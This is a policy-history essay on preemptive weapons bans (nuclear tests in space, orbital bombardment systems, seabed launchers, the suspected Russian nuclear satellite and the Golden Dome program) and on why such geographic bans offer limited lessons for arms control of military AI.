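The American tests began with an idea for missile defense. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, proposed exploding nuclear weapons above the atmosphere. The earth's magnetic field would trap electrons from each explosion, forming a shell of radiation that might disable missiles flying through it. His superior, Herbert York, gained the authority to try the idea in January 1958, when he became chief scientist of ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency. Eisenhower approved the experiment, called Argus, and a task force of nine ships and more than 4,000 men hurried to finish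 before a test moratorium began that autumn. According to *The Cosmic Bomb*, the magnetic field trapped the electrons as Christofilos had predicted. Eisenhower's science adviser reported that such electrons might damage electronics in space and disrupt radio around the world.

The moratorium lasted until August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would no longer observe it. By Buono's count, the United States exploded five nuclear weapons in space and the Soviet Union four. The main tests were:

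| Test | Date | Yield | Military question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argus 1, 2 and 3 (US) | 27 August to 6 September 1958 | About 2 kilotons each | Could trapped electrons disable missiles? |
| K-1 and K-2 (Soviet) | 27 October 1961 | 1.2 kilotons each | Would a nuclear-armed missile defense survive its own explosions? |
| Starfish Prime (US) | 9 July 1962 | 1.4 megatons | Could explosions disable missiles and satellites? |
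| K-3 and K-4 (Soviet) | October 1962 | 300 kilotons each | The same question as K-1 and K-2 |

Starfish Prime exploded about 248 miles above the Pacific. It put out hundreds of streetlamps on Oahu, roughly 900 miles away, and its radiation damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first. K-3 sent a current through 350 miles of telephone line in Kazakhstan and started a fire that burned down a power plant.

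These tests had funding and powerful sponsors. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to know whether nuclear explosions could defend against missiles and satellites, and the Soviet Union was developing a missile defense for Moscow. But Kennedy had begun to have doubts about them before the treaty. Less than a month after Starfish Prime, he asked whether more tests would "make a lunar journey prohibitive" and told officials to look for tests they could drop. He wanted no test that might interfere with astronaut Walter Schirra's upcoming flight. More than seven hundred British scientists demanded open discussion of future experiments in space.

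The test ban that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963 comes close to real restraint. Neither country has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since, whereas the earlier moratorium collapsed in less than three years. The ban probably lasted longer partly because both governments had more satellites to lose by then and had already learned much of what they wanted to know.

The ban stopped the tests but not the weapons developed from them. The Air Force used its results from the Pacific tests to develop Program 437, a rocket with a nuclear warhead for destroying satellites. Kennedy gave the project top priority in August 1963, the same month the three governments signed the test ban.

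### Bombs in orbit and on the Moon

In 1959 the Air Force's Special Weapons Center completed a secret study of exploding a nuclear weapon on the Moon. The ten-man team that did most of the research included Carl Sagan, then a doctoral student. According to the study, an explosion could reveal the Moon's structure, show what nuclear weapons might do in space warfare, and impress people on Earth. The Air Force also studied a lunar observatory whose plans included nuclear weapons. Neither idea became a program. Buono attributes the failure of such schemes to technical limits, tight budgets and public opinion, all of which were present years before the Outer Space Treaty.

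Bombardment satellites, which would have dropped nuclear warheads from orbit, had more support. In 1958 Generals Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt urged the Pentagon to begin research immediately, arguing that the Soviet Union might do the same. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Air Force it was "out of line" and forbade it to include such weapons in its plans. ARPA also had the Air Force stop calling its satellite program a weapons system, to give other countries less reason to protest when American satellites passed overhead. Eisenhower still allowed preliminary research. The Rand Corporation, a government-funded think tank, studied orbital weapons for two years, and the Air Force's missile division commissioned studies with titles such as "Earth Satellite Weapon System".

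Supporters of orbital weapons had a serious strategic argument. A force in orbit might survive a surprise attack on the ground, so a president could take time to check an alarm before ordering retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought such weapons might make a Soviet leader less confident of getting away with a first strike. He criticized opponents for treating a ban as a test of good intentions without asking whether the weapons would strengthen deterrence.

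The engineering was less favorable. A bomb released from a satellite keeps the satellite's speed and continues around the Earth unless a rocket slows it down. Bringing it straight down on a target would take a prohibitive amount of fuel. Robert Buchheim of Rand calculated that the task became reasonable if the bomb descended over several thousand miles, but a small error in speed or direction at the start of that descent can put the bomb far from its target. A single satellite also passes within reach of a target only at certain times, so a force ready to strike at any moment would need many satellites, and technicians could not easily repair them.

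Ground-based missiles avoided most of these problems. In April 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office (ODDR&E) concluded in its *Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program* that intercontinental missiles gave the Soviet Union "a cheaper and more effective weapon" than satellites carrying bombs. Missiles with decoys and multiple warheads could already overwhelm any defense the United States might build, so officials did not need to take bombs in orbit very seriously.

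ODDR&E was just as doubtful about shooting down missiles from orbit, the use that Wiesner suspected the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep open in 1963. A project called BAMBI would have required tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors and cost billions of dollars a year, perhaps tens of billions. The office called the concept "extremely dubious" and limited it to a small study and research on sensors.

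American bombardment satellites had sponsors but never got beyond design studies, and Quarles rejected them five years before the UN resolution. The charge of disinterest is fair for the civilians who ran the Pentagon, but not for LeMay or Putt.

### The Soviet orbital missile

The Soviet Union did build a nuclear weapon that would travel through orbit. It began work on the fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) in 1961, and three design teams produced competing missiles. In 1965 the government chose Mikhail Yangel's R-36-O over the other two. It weighed 180 tons and could carry a warhead of two to three megatons.

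An ordinary intercontinental missile climbed 600 to 1,200 miles, high enough for American radars in Alaska, Greenland and England to give about fifteen minutes' warning. The Soviet missile could fly as low as 125 miles and approach the United States from the south, which those radars did not cover. The Soviet Union tested it from December 1965 to August 1971. *A Celestial Magna Carta* notes that one successful test took place two days before Dobrynin signed the Outer Space Treaty. The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers, beginning in 1968, according to The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*.

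McNamara revealed the Soviet program on 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, and concluded that it did not violate Article IV. He had seen no evidence that the test missiles carried nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not ban developing or testing a system that could. He also thought that Article IV was meant to stop governments from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a means of terror or blackmail. The Soviet missiles, like ordinary ones, would presumably carry warheads into space only in a war.

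Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the government's space council, disagreed the next day. He argued that an object is in orbit once it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, even if its owner brings it down before it completes a circuit. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff accepted this as physics but not as an interpretation of the treaty. He was more worried that McNamara had drawn too sharp a line between partial and complete orbits, because the Soviet missile clearly could fly more than one orbit. If the Soviet Union tested it over several orbits without a warhead, officials would have trouble explaining whether that was a violation.

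McNamara's reading also suited American plans. A broader ban might have covered Program 437 and the Spartan missile-defense interceptor, both of which would have carried nuclear warheads into space in wartime. But his main argument follows from the treaty's text, which prohibits placing nuclear weapons in orbit and does not mention unarmed test vehicles. Welsh's point would be stronger if the Soviet Union had launched a live warhead, even for part of an orbit.

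FOBS had funding and sponsors, and the treaty did not stop it, but it may have affected how the system flew. The Soviet Union defended FOBS by saying it would not complete an orbit. If the Soviets limited the flight to comply with the treaty, that would count as a redesign. The limit also has a simple military explanation, because a warhead that comes down on its first pass gives the enemy less time to respond.

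The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, banned fractional orbital missiles by name. It required the Soviet Union to dismantle 12 of the 18 launchers and let it convert the other six for testing. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but the Soviet Union retired the system by 1983. By then American satellites could detect a missile launched in any direction, so the southern route was worth much less. SALT II is better evidence of restraint than the Outer Space Treaty, but it was ordinary disarmament, agreed eleven years after deployment began and after the weapon had lost much of its value.

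### Missiles on the ocean floor

At a meeting of the Committee of Principals on 14 May 1968, ACDA's director, William Foster, asked what weapons the Pentagon was considering for the seabed. General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, named four, as the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals* (1968) shows:

- ULM was a submarine carrying intercontinental missiles.
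- Turtle was a vehicle that would crawl or sit on the bottom.
- Sinbad was a submersible in three sections. The middle one would stay in place, and the others would provide transport and support.
- Rocksite was a set of tunnels for missiles in sealed capsules.

Wheeler added that none of them was in the Pentagon's five-year program. He wanted the group to think about what the country might need in twenty years, when improvements in Soviet weapons might make the ocean floor an attractive place for missiles.

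Others at the meeting doubted the idea was practical. Nitze said that by 1969 the United States would be able to reach 4,000 feet, about a third of the ocean's average depth. Edward Wenk, a White House adviser on ocean policy, replied that this depended on a single small research submarine, which had cost $60 million, and that a weapons system would cost far more. Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, raised the problems of theft and accidental triggering. Any seabed force that seriously threatened the United States would also need a communications system, which American intelligence might detect.

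The Pentagon conceded most of this within a month. In the memorandum that Nitze forwarded in June, Defense Secretary Clifford wrote that his department agreed with the other agencies on several points. It agreed that most fixed systems at sea would require more money, industry and manpower than either submarines or land-based missiles, and that the proposed ban would not prohibit any weapon in the Pentagon's current or projected plans. But the department would not agree that the ban would save money or that the weapons would never be useful.

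A submarine could move if an enemy found it and return to port for repairs, whereas a launcher fixed to the seabed would remain an easy target once located. By 1968 the US Navy had 41 submarines carrying ballistic missiles.

The Navy and its contractors put more work into ULM, which became the Trident submarine program. In System Planning Corporation's *An Assessment of Small Submarines and Encapsulation of Ballistic Missiles* (1980), a survey for the Navy, most of the studies from the 1960s concern missiles in capsules carried outside a submarine's pressure hull. Lockheed, Boeing and General Dynamics worked on the idea. In 1967 Lockheed estimated the ten-year cost at about $8.2 billion for the missile system and $292 million for the capsules. In 1969, studies strongly favored missiles without capsules, because they allowed submarine designs that were at least as good and had less development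 risk. The survey's findings concern engineering, cost and performance, not the Seabed Treaty, which would have permitted a submarine with capsules.

The Seabed Treaty did not end interest in resting missiles on the ocean floor. In 1974, two years after it took effect, a joint Navy and industry study included a "small, slow, bottom-sitting submersible" with missiles in external capsules. Such a vessel could be lawful as a submarine if it could navigate in the water above the seabed.

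American officials had shaped the treaty to leave room for such ideas. In May 1969 the State Department told its diplomats that banning only fixed weapons would protect the option of mobile systems "if required in future". During the negotiations the United States gave up part of that option by agreeing to ban vehicles that could only crawl. The nearest thing to an American sacrifice on the seabed was therefore the unfunded Turtle, or at least a version of it that could not swim.

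### Show, maneuver or step

Historians have argued mainly about the Outer Space Treaty, and Buono reviews their dispute in *A Celestial Magna Carta*. During the 1980s debate over President Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space, Walter McDougall wrote that the treaty was "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. He mocked diplomats for celebrating as if astronauts would otherwise have fought a colonial war on the Moon. The political scientist Everett Dolman calls the treaty a "slick diplomatic maneuver" that gave the United States time and checked Soviet expansion. Hal Brands thinks it helped create an atmosphere that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the first limits on missiles and missile defenses possible.

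McDougall is largely right about the Moon and about American bombardment satellites. Dolman makes a different argument, though critics of the treaty often make both. If the treaty checked Soviet expansion, it imposed some real restraint, whatever the American motives were.

The order of events fits Brands's argument, but it does not show that one treaty led to the next. Some American officials worried that small agreements might distract from large ones. In October 1963 Rusk warned that moving too quickly on less significant matters could create "the illusion of progress", according to the State Department. In 1968 Foster gave a more modest reason for the seabed treaty. He agreed that a missile freeze was more important, but said the United States could discuss that only with the Soviet Union, whereas the UN was already debating the seabed and Washington needed a position.

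Buono sees the space treaty as the result of a decade of legal argument about what governments should not do in space, and of pressure from developing countries. He rejects both the idea that it was an empty gesture and the idea that it reliably kept the Cold War out of space. He notes that it did little to slow the development of anti-satellite and other conventional space weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. He explains the 1963 resolution partly by public feeling about space, the American image abroad, the protection of spy satellites and fear of an unpredictable arms race.

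These are convincing reasons for governments to have signed, but they do not show that the ban stopped a weapon. Buono's evidence supports the critics, since Quarles rejected bombardment satellites long before there was an agreement. But it also shows that generals wanted the weapon and civilians refused it, so "disinterest" is too simple a word for the government's position. A later administration could have reversed Quarles's order without consulting other countries.

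### Raising the later cost

Even if the parties to these treaties gave up nothing they wanted at the time, the bans may make the weapons harder to acquire later. An air force that wants a bombardment satellite must persuade its government to leave or break a treaty as well as to pay for the weapon. Diplomats have a reason to object, and companies have less reason to invest in a product they may never be allowed to sell.

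The Joint Chiefs evidently expected a ban to have some effect of this kind. In the paper that Ware forwarded in 1969, they opposed the seabed treaty to protect possible future programs. That would have made less sense if they had expected a later government to ignore the treaty.

Project Excalibur, part of Reagan's missile-defense research in the 1980s, also fits the theory. It aimed to use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles. As The Space Review describes it, a missile would have carried the device into space only after a war began, so it would not have broken the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The project had sponsors and funding, but its designers may also have kept the device out of orbit because it would have been exposed to attack there. Without records of their reasons, it is impossible to say how much the treaty mattered.

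Anti-satellite weapons offer a rough comparison, because no treaty generally prohibited them. Gallagher and Steinbruner write in *Origins of the Rules for Space* that neither superpower made a sustained effort to deploy them on a large scale, although they were technically feasible. The United States reduced funding for research on non-nuclear versions under Nixon, and the Soviet Union stopped its tests in 1971. The restraint then weakened. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1976, and the United States began developing a more advanced weapon and destroyed one of its own satellites in a 1985 test.

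Over the same period, neither country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. This contrast is consistent with a legal ban lasting longer than an informal understanding, but demand for the two weapons also differed. Satellites were becoming more useful to armies and navies, which made them better targets, while orbital bombs remained a poor substitute for missiles. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the law.

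The treaty's added restraint was also limited. The Soviet Union developed FOBS without openly breaking the treaty, and McNamara's interpretation let both countries prepare nuclear weapons for use in space during a war. In 1963, ACDA wrote that a ban on orbiting warheads "would not relieve us of the necessity of defensive precautions", and it hoped only to avoid a cycle in which each new space weapon led the other side to build a countermeasure. This view is the most plausible, but events since 2020 are a harder test of it than the Cold War, when neither government seems to have come to want the specific things it had renounced.

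### Missing records

Most of the US Air Force's late-1950s studies of orbital weapons are still secret, and Buono had to infer the purpose of several from their titles. The secret studies might show that bombardment satellites had more money or support than the available evidence suggests.

The Soviet side is much harder to judge. American minutes record what Rusk, Nitze and the Joint Chiefs said as they decided, but comparable Soviet minutes are scarce. For the decision to resume nuclear testing in 1961, Buono relies partly on the recollections of the physicist Andrei Sakharov and Khrushchev's son Sergei. American intelligence is a weak substitute. In a 1962 estimate of the Soviet space program, the CIA described its ability to identify military projects as "poor".

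Soviet records could show whether the armed forces ever asked to keep warheads in orbit, whether designers proposed seabed launchers, and why the government retired FOBS. If they include an order from 1963 to 1967 for Yangel's designers to bring the warhead down before it completed an orbit, and the order gives the UN resolution or the treaty as the reason, it would be better evidence of restraint than anything in the American files.

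## Durability when the banned option becomes attractive

A preemptive ban is easy to keep while nobody wants the weapon. It becomes harder to keep when new technology or a new rivalry makes the weapon valuable, because a party that gave up little by joining then has a reason to escape. That party can breach the ban openly or secretly, withdraw lawfully by following the exit clause, or develop a weapon that does a similar job but falls just outside the treaty's wording.

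Nuclear weapons in orbit have become more attractive because there are many more satellites to attack. In the 1960s officials mostly judged orbital bombs as a way to hit targets on the ground, and missiles did that better. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, notes that only 24 satellites were in orbit when Starfish Prime exploded in 1962 or were launched in the weeks after. About 15,800 working satellites are now in orbit, and Western armed forces depend on them more than Russia's do. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), Russia, like the Soviet Union before it, regards destroying American satellites as part of its plan for nuclear war.

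This change undermines Wiesner and Vance's 1960s argument that a few hidden warheads would hardly matter, because one warhead may be enough against satellites. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead into* (2026) gives an expert estimate that a single explosion would disable a third of the satellites in low orbit within hours or days.

### The suspected Russian satellite

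In February 2024 Mike Turner, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, pressed the Biden administration to declassify information about a "serious national security threat". The White House then confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon. Cook (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, recalls that unnamed officials described the weapon as nuclear-capable.

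American officials linked the program to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched shortly before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russia said the satellite was testing equipment exposed to radiation and heavy charged particles. Meduza reported that the satellite may have failed in late 2024. An experimental satellite without a warhead would not break Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, even if it tested parts for a weapon that would.

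Russia denied the American allegation, and President Putin said his country opposed placing nuclear weapons in space. In April 2024, however, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution from the United States and Japan that reaffirmed the Article IV ban. Thirteen members voted for the draft and China abstained. Russia had tried to amend the draft to cover all weapons in space.

The sponsors, joined by Argentina, took the issue to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Kuramitsu (2024), in *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*, reports that the Assembly adopted their resolution on 2 December 2024 by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Russia again proposed amendments, one extending the ban to every kind of weapon and another calling for new, verifiable agreements. It argued that reaffirming only the existing ban could seem to legitimize other weapons in orbit. The Assembly's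 disarmament committee rejected the amendments by 66 votes to 41 and 65 to 42, with 49 abstentions each time. Almost all governments supported the existing rule, but fewer than half of those voting or abstaining in the committee opposed each amendment.

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Weapons of mass destruction in outer space* (2024) goes further than the treaty by urging states not to develop nuclear weapons specifically designed for orbit. A Russian diplomat could therefore no longer defend such a program as Dobrynin did in 1965, but the new request is not binding either.

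In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency again reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. The agency warned of the "rapid and sudden loss or degradation of thousands of satellites" (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November three German news organizations reported that Russia had kept a finished satellite, called Sputnik-S, near Moscow for several years. Western intelligence services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days. The Kremlin's spokesman said the reports were hardly worth taking seriously.

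The evidence that Russia is developing the weapon is stronger than the evidence that it is about to launch one. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that the German stories variously say Russia "could" launch, that Western services "assume" it intends to, and that it "apparently plans" to. They do not say how confident the intelligence services are, and it is unclear whether the reporters saw the original warnings. Cole (2026), in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*, reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said he did not think there was evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit. At the end of November there was still no public evidence that any country had ever done so.

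If the German reports are correct, Russia has not yet violated the treaty, because no article prohibits a finished weapon on the ground. Launching it would breach Article IV, as Cotterell explains, even if Russia never detonated it. Russia could withdraw first, but that requires a year's notice, so to launch lawfully in December 2026, it would have had to give notice by December 2025. Its embassy in Berlin instead says that Russia "strictly adheres" to the treaty.

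A satellite that has been ready for years would also be the best test so far of whether the ban restrains anyone. Unlike the American bombardment satellites of the 1950s, it would be a finished weapon with a budget and presumably powerful sponsors. The treaty may be one reason Russia has not launched it. But Russia may also be saving it for a crisis, or the satellite may not work. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

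### Weapons outside the text

Several other projects come close to the treaties' limits. The table assumes that each weapon is what press reports or its own government describe.

| Development | Relevant article | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 glide-vehicle test, without a warhead | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | No |
| The same vehicle kept in orbit with a nuclear warhead | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | Yes |
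| American interceptors in orbit with conventional warheads | Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | No, though some lawyers see a conflict with Article I |
| Poseidon traveling through the water | Seabed Treaty, Article I | No |
| Poseidon waiting in a container on the deep seabed | Seabed Treaty, Article I | Probably |
| A nuclear missile launcher on the deep seabed | Seabed Treaty, Article I | Yes |
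| The same launcher within 12 miles of Russia's own coast | Seabed Treaty, Articles I and II | No |

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that a Chinese hypersonic glide vehicle had flown around the world that summer and come down in China. Such a vehicle maneuvers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can carry a nuclear warhead. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. If the press account is right, the system resembles the Soviet FOBS, and the test would be lawful under McNamara's 1967 interpretation.

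The Space Review takes his argument further and holds that a nuclear weapon could lawfully complete several orbits if a government launched it only as an act of war. That is harder to accept, because a warhead circling the Earth is in orbit whatever its owner intends, and during a crisis nobody else could tell whether the owner was about to attack or making a threat.

The most expensive of these projects is an American missile shield, later named Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 and which would include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, writes that this would be the first time a state had openly deployed weapon systems in orbit, though the Soviet Union secretly test-fired a cannon from a space station in the 1970s. Article IV would allow interceptors with conventional warheads, the gap India criticized in 1966.

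The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited space-based missile defenses, including such interceptors. This part of the treaty was a preemptive ban, because no government had missile interceptors in orbit at the time. In the 1980s the Soviet Union cited the treaty against Reagan's missile-defense plan (Ancona 2025, *"Astropolitics" and weaponisation of space*). The ban ended when the United States lawfully withdrew from the treaty, six months after giving notice in December 2001.

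The Pentagon puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). By August 2026 the program had committed 90 percent of its available money (Aerospace America, *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, 2026). That month its head, General Michael Guetlein, warned that there would be "no Golden Dome" unless Congress made funding a priority (Novelly, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026).

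In November, Senate appropriators cut deeply into the administration's $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The program's deputy director said work was continuing with money from the previous fiscal year (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The interceptors may never reach orbit in large numbers, but the contracts are already creating a constituency for them. A ban on conventional weapons in orbit would therefore be harder for Washington to accept now than in 2024.

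Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead and a very long range, raises similar questions at sea. Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run during the test. The Space Review notes that the Seabed Treaty does not mention submersibles, so a torpedo traveling through the water is outside the ban. If Russia left a Poseidon in a container on the deep seabed, it could argue that the torpedo is exempt because it can navigate like a submarine. But Leonard's exception in 1969 was for ships and similar vehicles, and a torpedo is itself a weapon, so leaving it there would probably count as emplacement.

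Press reports also describe a Russian missile, Skif, that would wait on the seabed until it received a signal to launch, though little public evidence about it is available. Placing a launcher for a nuclear version on the deep seabed would violate Article I, but tests reportedly took place in the White Sea, where the ban may not apply.

The 1991 START treaty closed some of these gaps for the two largest nuclear powers. It banned both systems for putting nuclear weapons into full or partial orbit and missile launchers on the seabed, including the beds of internal waters. It expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, did not repeat either ban. China was not a party to START.

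### What holds a ban up

Reciprocity discourages a breach when each side fears a response in kind, but it works less well when one side has less to lose. Russia depends less on satellites than the United States does, so an American nuclear weapon in orbit would threaten Russia less than a Russian one would threaten the United States. The United States could respond in other ways, and the German military's cyber and information warfare command has already proposed developing weapons that could neutralize such a satellite. Russia would have to weigh such responses even if it did not fear a copy of its weapon.

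William Alberque, a former NATO nonproliferation official, told Cook that an explosion would probably also destroy Russia's own satellites and those of its allies, including China. This is a strong reason not to detonate the weapon, but a weaker reason not to launch it. A government might put it in orbit to frighten others and hope never to use it, which is the peacetime blackmail that McNamara thought Article IV was meant to prevent. China's dependence on satellites may help discourage a launch too, because Russia would have to consider how its most important partner would react.

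Reputation seems to matter at least a little, since Russia keeps denying the charge and citing the treaty. Alberque thinks a German general's public warning in June 2026 was an attempt to dissuade Russia through exposure. But exposure works only if other countries believe the accusation, and the Outer Space Treaty has no procedure for checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. Three research organizations concluded in November 2026 that verification was "feasible", according to Cotterell. Their proposals include jointly testing ways to detect a warhead in orbit and inviting inspectors to examine satellites before launch. Governments with secret satellites would probably object to such inspections, as the United States did in 1962.

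Exit clauses can strengthen a ban by giving a government that wants to leave a reason to do so openly. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, which gives other countries time to bargain or prepare. But giving notice also puts the departing government at a disadvantage by revealing its plans. A party that can lawfully develop and store the weapon has little reason to give notice until it is ready to launch, and by then it may not want to wait. The Madrid Protocol's exit process for the Antarctic mining ban is much slower, which protects the ban better but may be less acceptable to a government worried about its security.

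### Outdated rules or a working norm

In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (2026), the astronomers John Barentine and Aparna Venkatesan call the treaty "a weak legal instrument" that depends on goodwill and has no real means of enforcement. They still consider it the best option available. Ancona also finds existing law insufficient as more countries and companies operate in orbit and more equipment has both civilian and military uses.

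These criticisms fit Golden Dome and the Chinese test better than they fit Sputnik-S. Article IV doesn't adequately address conventional weapons and partial orbits, but it clearly bans putting a satellite with a nuclear warhead into orbit. The difficulty in that case is getting a powerful country to obey the ban.

The opposing view is that the protests, votes and denials show that the norm still holds. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within that rule, whether or not the conduct was justified. Russia has never claimed a right to orbit nuclear weapons. In October 2026 it asked UN members to commit legally to placing no weapons in space, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported.

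But support for a rule does not prove that a country is following it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous program to make them. Russia's proposals for a wider space ban could be sincere, or a way to oppose Golden Dome and change the subject. The United States has objected for years that the draft treaty Russia and China introduced in 2008 lacks adequate verification. According to Raju, the United States and Israel cast the only votes in 2025 against the Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space.

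Governments do have places to negotiate. The UN disarmament office's page *Outer Space* describes a working group that can make recommendations on space weapons until 2028. On 19 November 2026, four days before the German reports, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention space.

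If Russia did put a nuclear weapon in orbit, the ban's survival would depend largely on how the other space powers responded. The ban on chemical weapons has survived Syria's use of them, partly because few governments took it as permission to do the same. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit could likewise survive a single violator, but probably not if the United States or China responded by putting its own nuclear weapon in orbit.

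## Geographic domains and general-purpose technologies

If Russia launched Sputnik-S with a nuclear warhead aboard, proving a breach of the Outer Space Treaty would only require showing what the satellite carried and where it was. Nobody would have to prove what Russia intended or consider what else its rockets were used for. Rules for military AI can rarely be this simple because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning it has many civilian and military uses. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine.

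Two of the conditions for an easy early ban, a clear line and violations that others can see, depend partly on what is being banned. The table compares Antarctica, outer space and the seabed with AI on five points that affect these conditions. Some of the times in the last row are rough estimates.

| | Antarctica | Orbit | Deep seabed | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the boundary lies | 60° South | Wherever an object circles the Earth | 12 miles from the coast | No agreed definition |
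| Whether presence reveals use | Usually | For a large force, but not for one satellite | For a large structure | Rarely |
| Whether civilian activity can be kept apart | Mostly | Fairly easily until about 1970 | Mostly | Seldom |
| How many could enter | 12 governments were active there in 1958 | 3 countries had launched satellites by January 1967 | The superpowers and perhaps a few others | Anyone who can run a downloaded model |
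| How quickly a party could reverse its restraint | A season or more | A year or more | Probably years | Minutes for an update, longer for training and tactics |

### How AI differs from a place

Most cases fall plainly on one side of a geographic boundary, although no treaty specifies the height at which space begins and the seabed limit is uncertain in waters such as the White Sea. "AI", by contrast, covers so many techniques that Lamberth and Scharre liken a rule of "No AI" to a nineteenth-century rule of "No industrialization". Even a narrower term may not help. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law, writes for the Hoover Institution that governments have no universally accepted definition of an autonomous weapon.

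Unlike a nuclear missile launcher on the ocean floor, software usually has peaceful uses, and outsiders often cannot see it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, and that an observer who can see a vehicle's sensors still cannot see the algorithm that uses them. Trabucco contrasts this with chemical weapons, whose stockpiles inspectors could count and destroy.

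Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate because both can use the same model. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and all four also sold similar models to the public. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a model the American company Meta had released for anyone to download.

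This overlap makes inspection more dangerous for the host. Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and civilian industry use them. Technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, because adequate inspections would expose too many unrelated secrets. The only agreement they found there was the ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system. They predict that AI will also fall into the dead zone, but their data exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as electricity, and much military AI does the same.

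The number of countries that would have to agree depends on which stage of AI a treaty covers. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, which few companies can afford. Running a finished model takes far less computing power, and copies of it spread. The first version of Llama leaked onto the internet even though Meta had tried to limit access. Training also takes less computing power over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, after three years, a job that once took 1,000 chips would take about 63. A limit on training the largest models might therefore need only a few countries to agree at first, but it would have to keep tightening to cover the same abilities.

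Restraint in software is also easy to reverse. According to a 1963 American estimate, an orbital weapon needed at least a year of testing, but a government that had promised not to use certain software could pass an inspection and install it after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre discuss devices that would alert inspectors to any change in a weapon's code, but a routine update on the eve of a war might then look like cheating. Engineers could instead build the permitted code into chips that nobody can rewrite, so cheating would require new hardware. Installing banned software would not instantly produce a usable force, however, because commanders who had never trained with it might hesitate to rely on it in battle.

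### The balloon declaration of 1899

Governments have also made early bans that were not tied to a place. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, they agreed not to launch projectiles or explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The text, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*, applied only in wars between parties and stopped binding them if a non-party joined the fighting.

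Armies had already used balloons on a small scale, and Austria had sent unmanned ones carrying bombs over Venice in 1849. But nobody yet had an aircraft that could carry a useful load of bombs and steer to a target. The American delegate William Crozier, an army officer, asked for the five-year limit because he thought balloons were too inaccurate to be worth using then, but that better aircraft might one day shorten wars.

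The ban expired on 4 September 1905. By then Count Zeppelin had flown his first airship and the Wright brothers their first airplane. Governments renewed the ban in 1907, to last until a third peace conference, and Britain ratified the new text two years later, as the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910) records. But progress in aviation had made the great powers more cautious about giving up bombing. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons*, a page in a Swedish legal database, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. In 1911 Italy bombed Ottoman positions in Libya from an airplane. The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is still formally in force.

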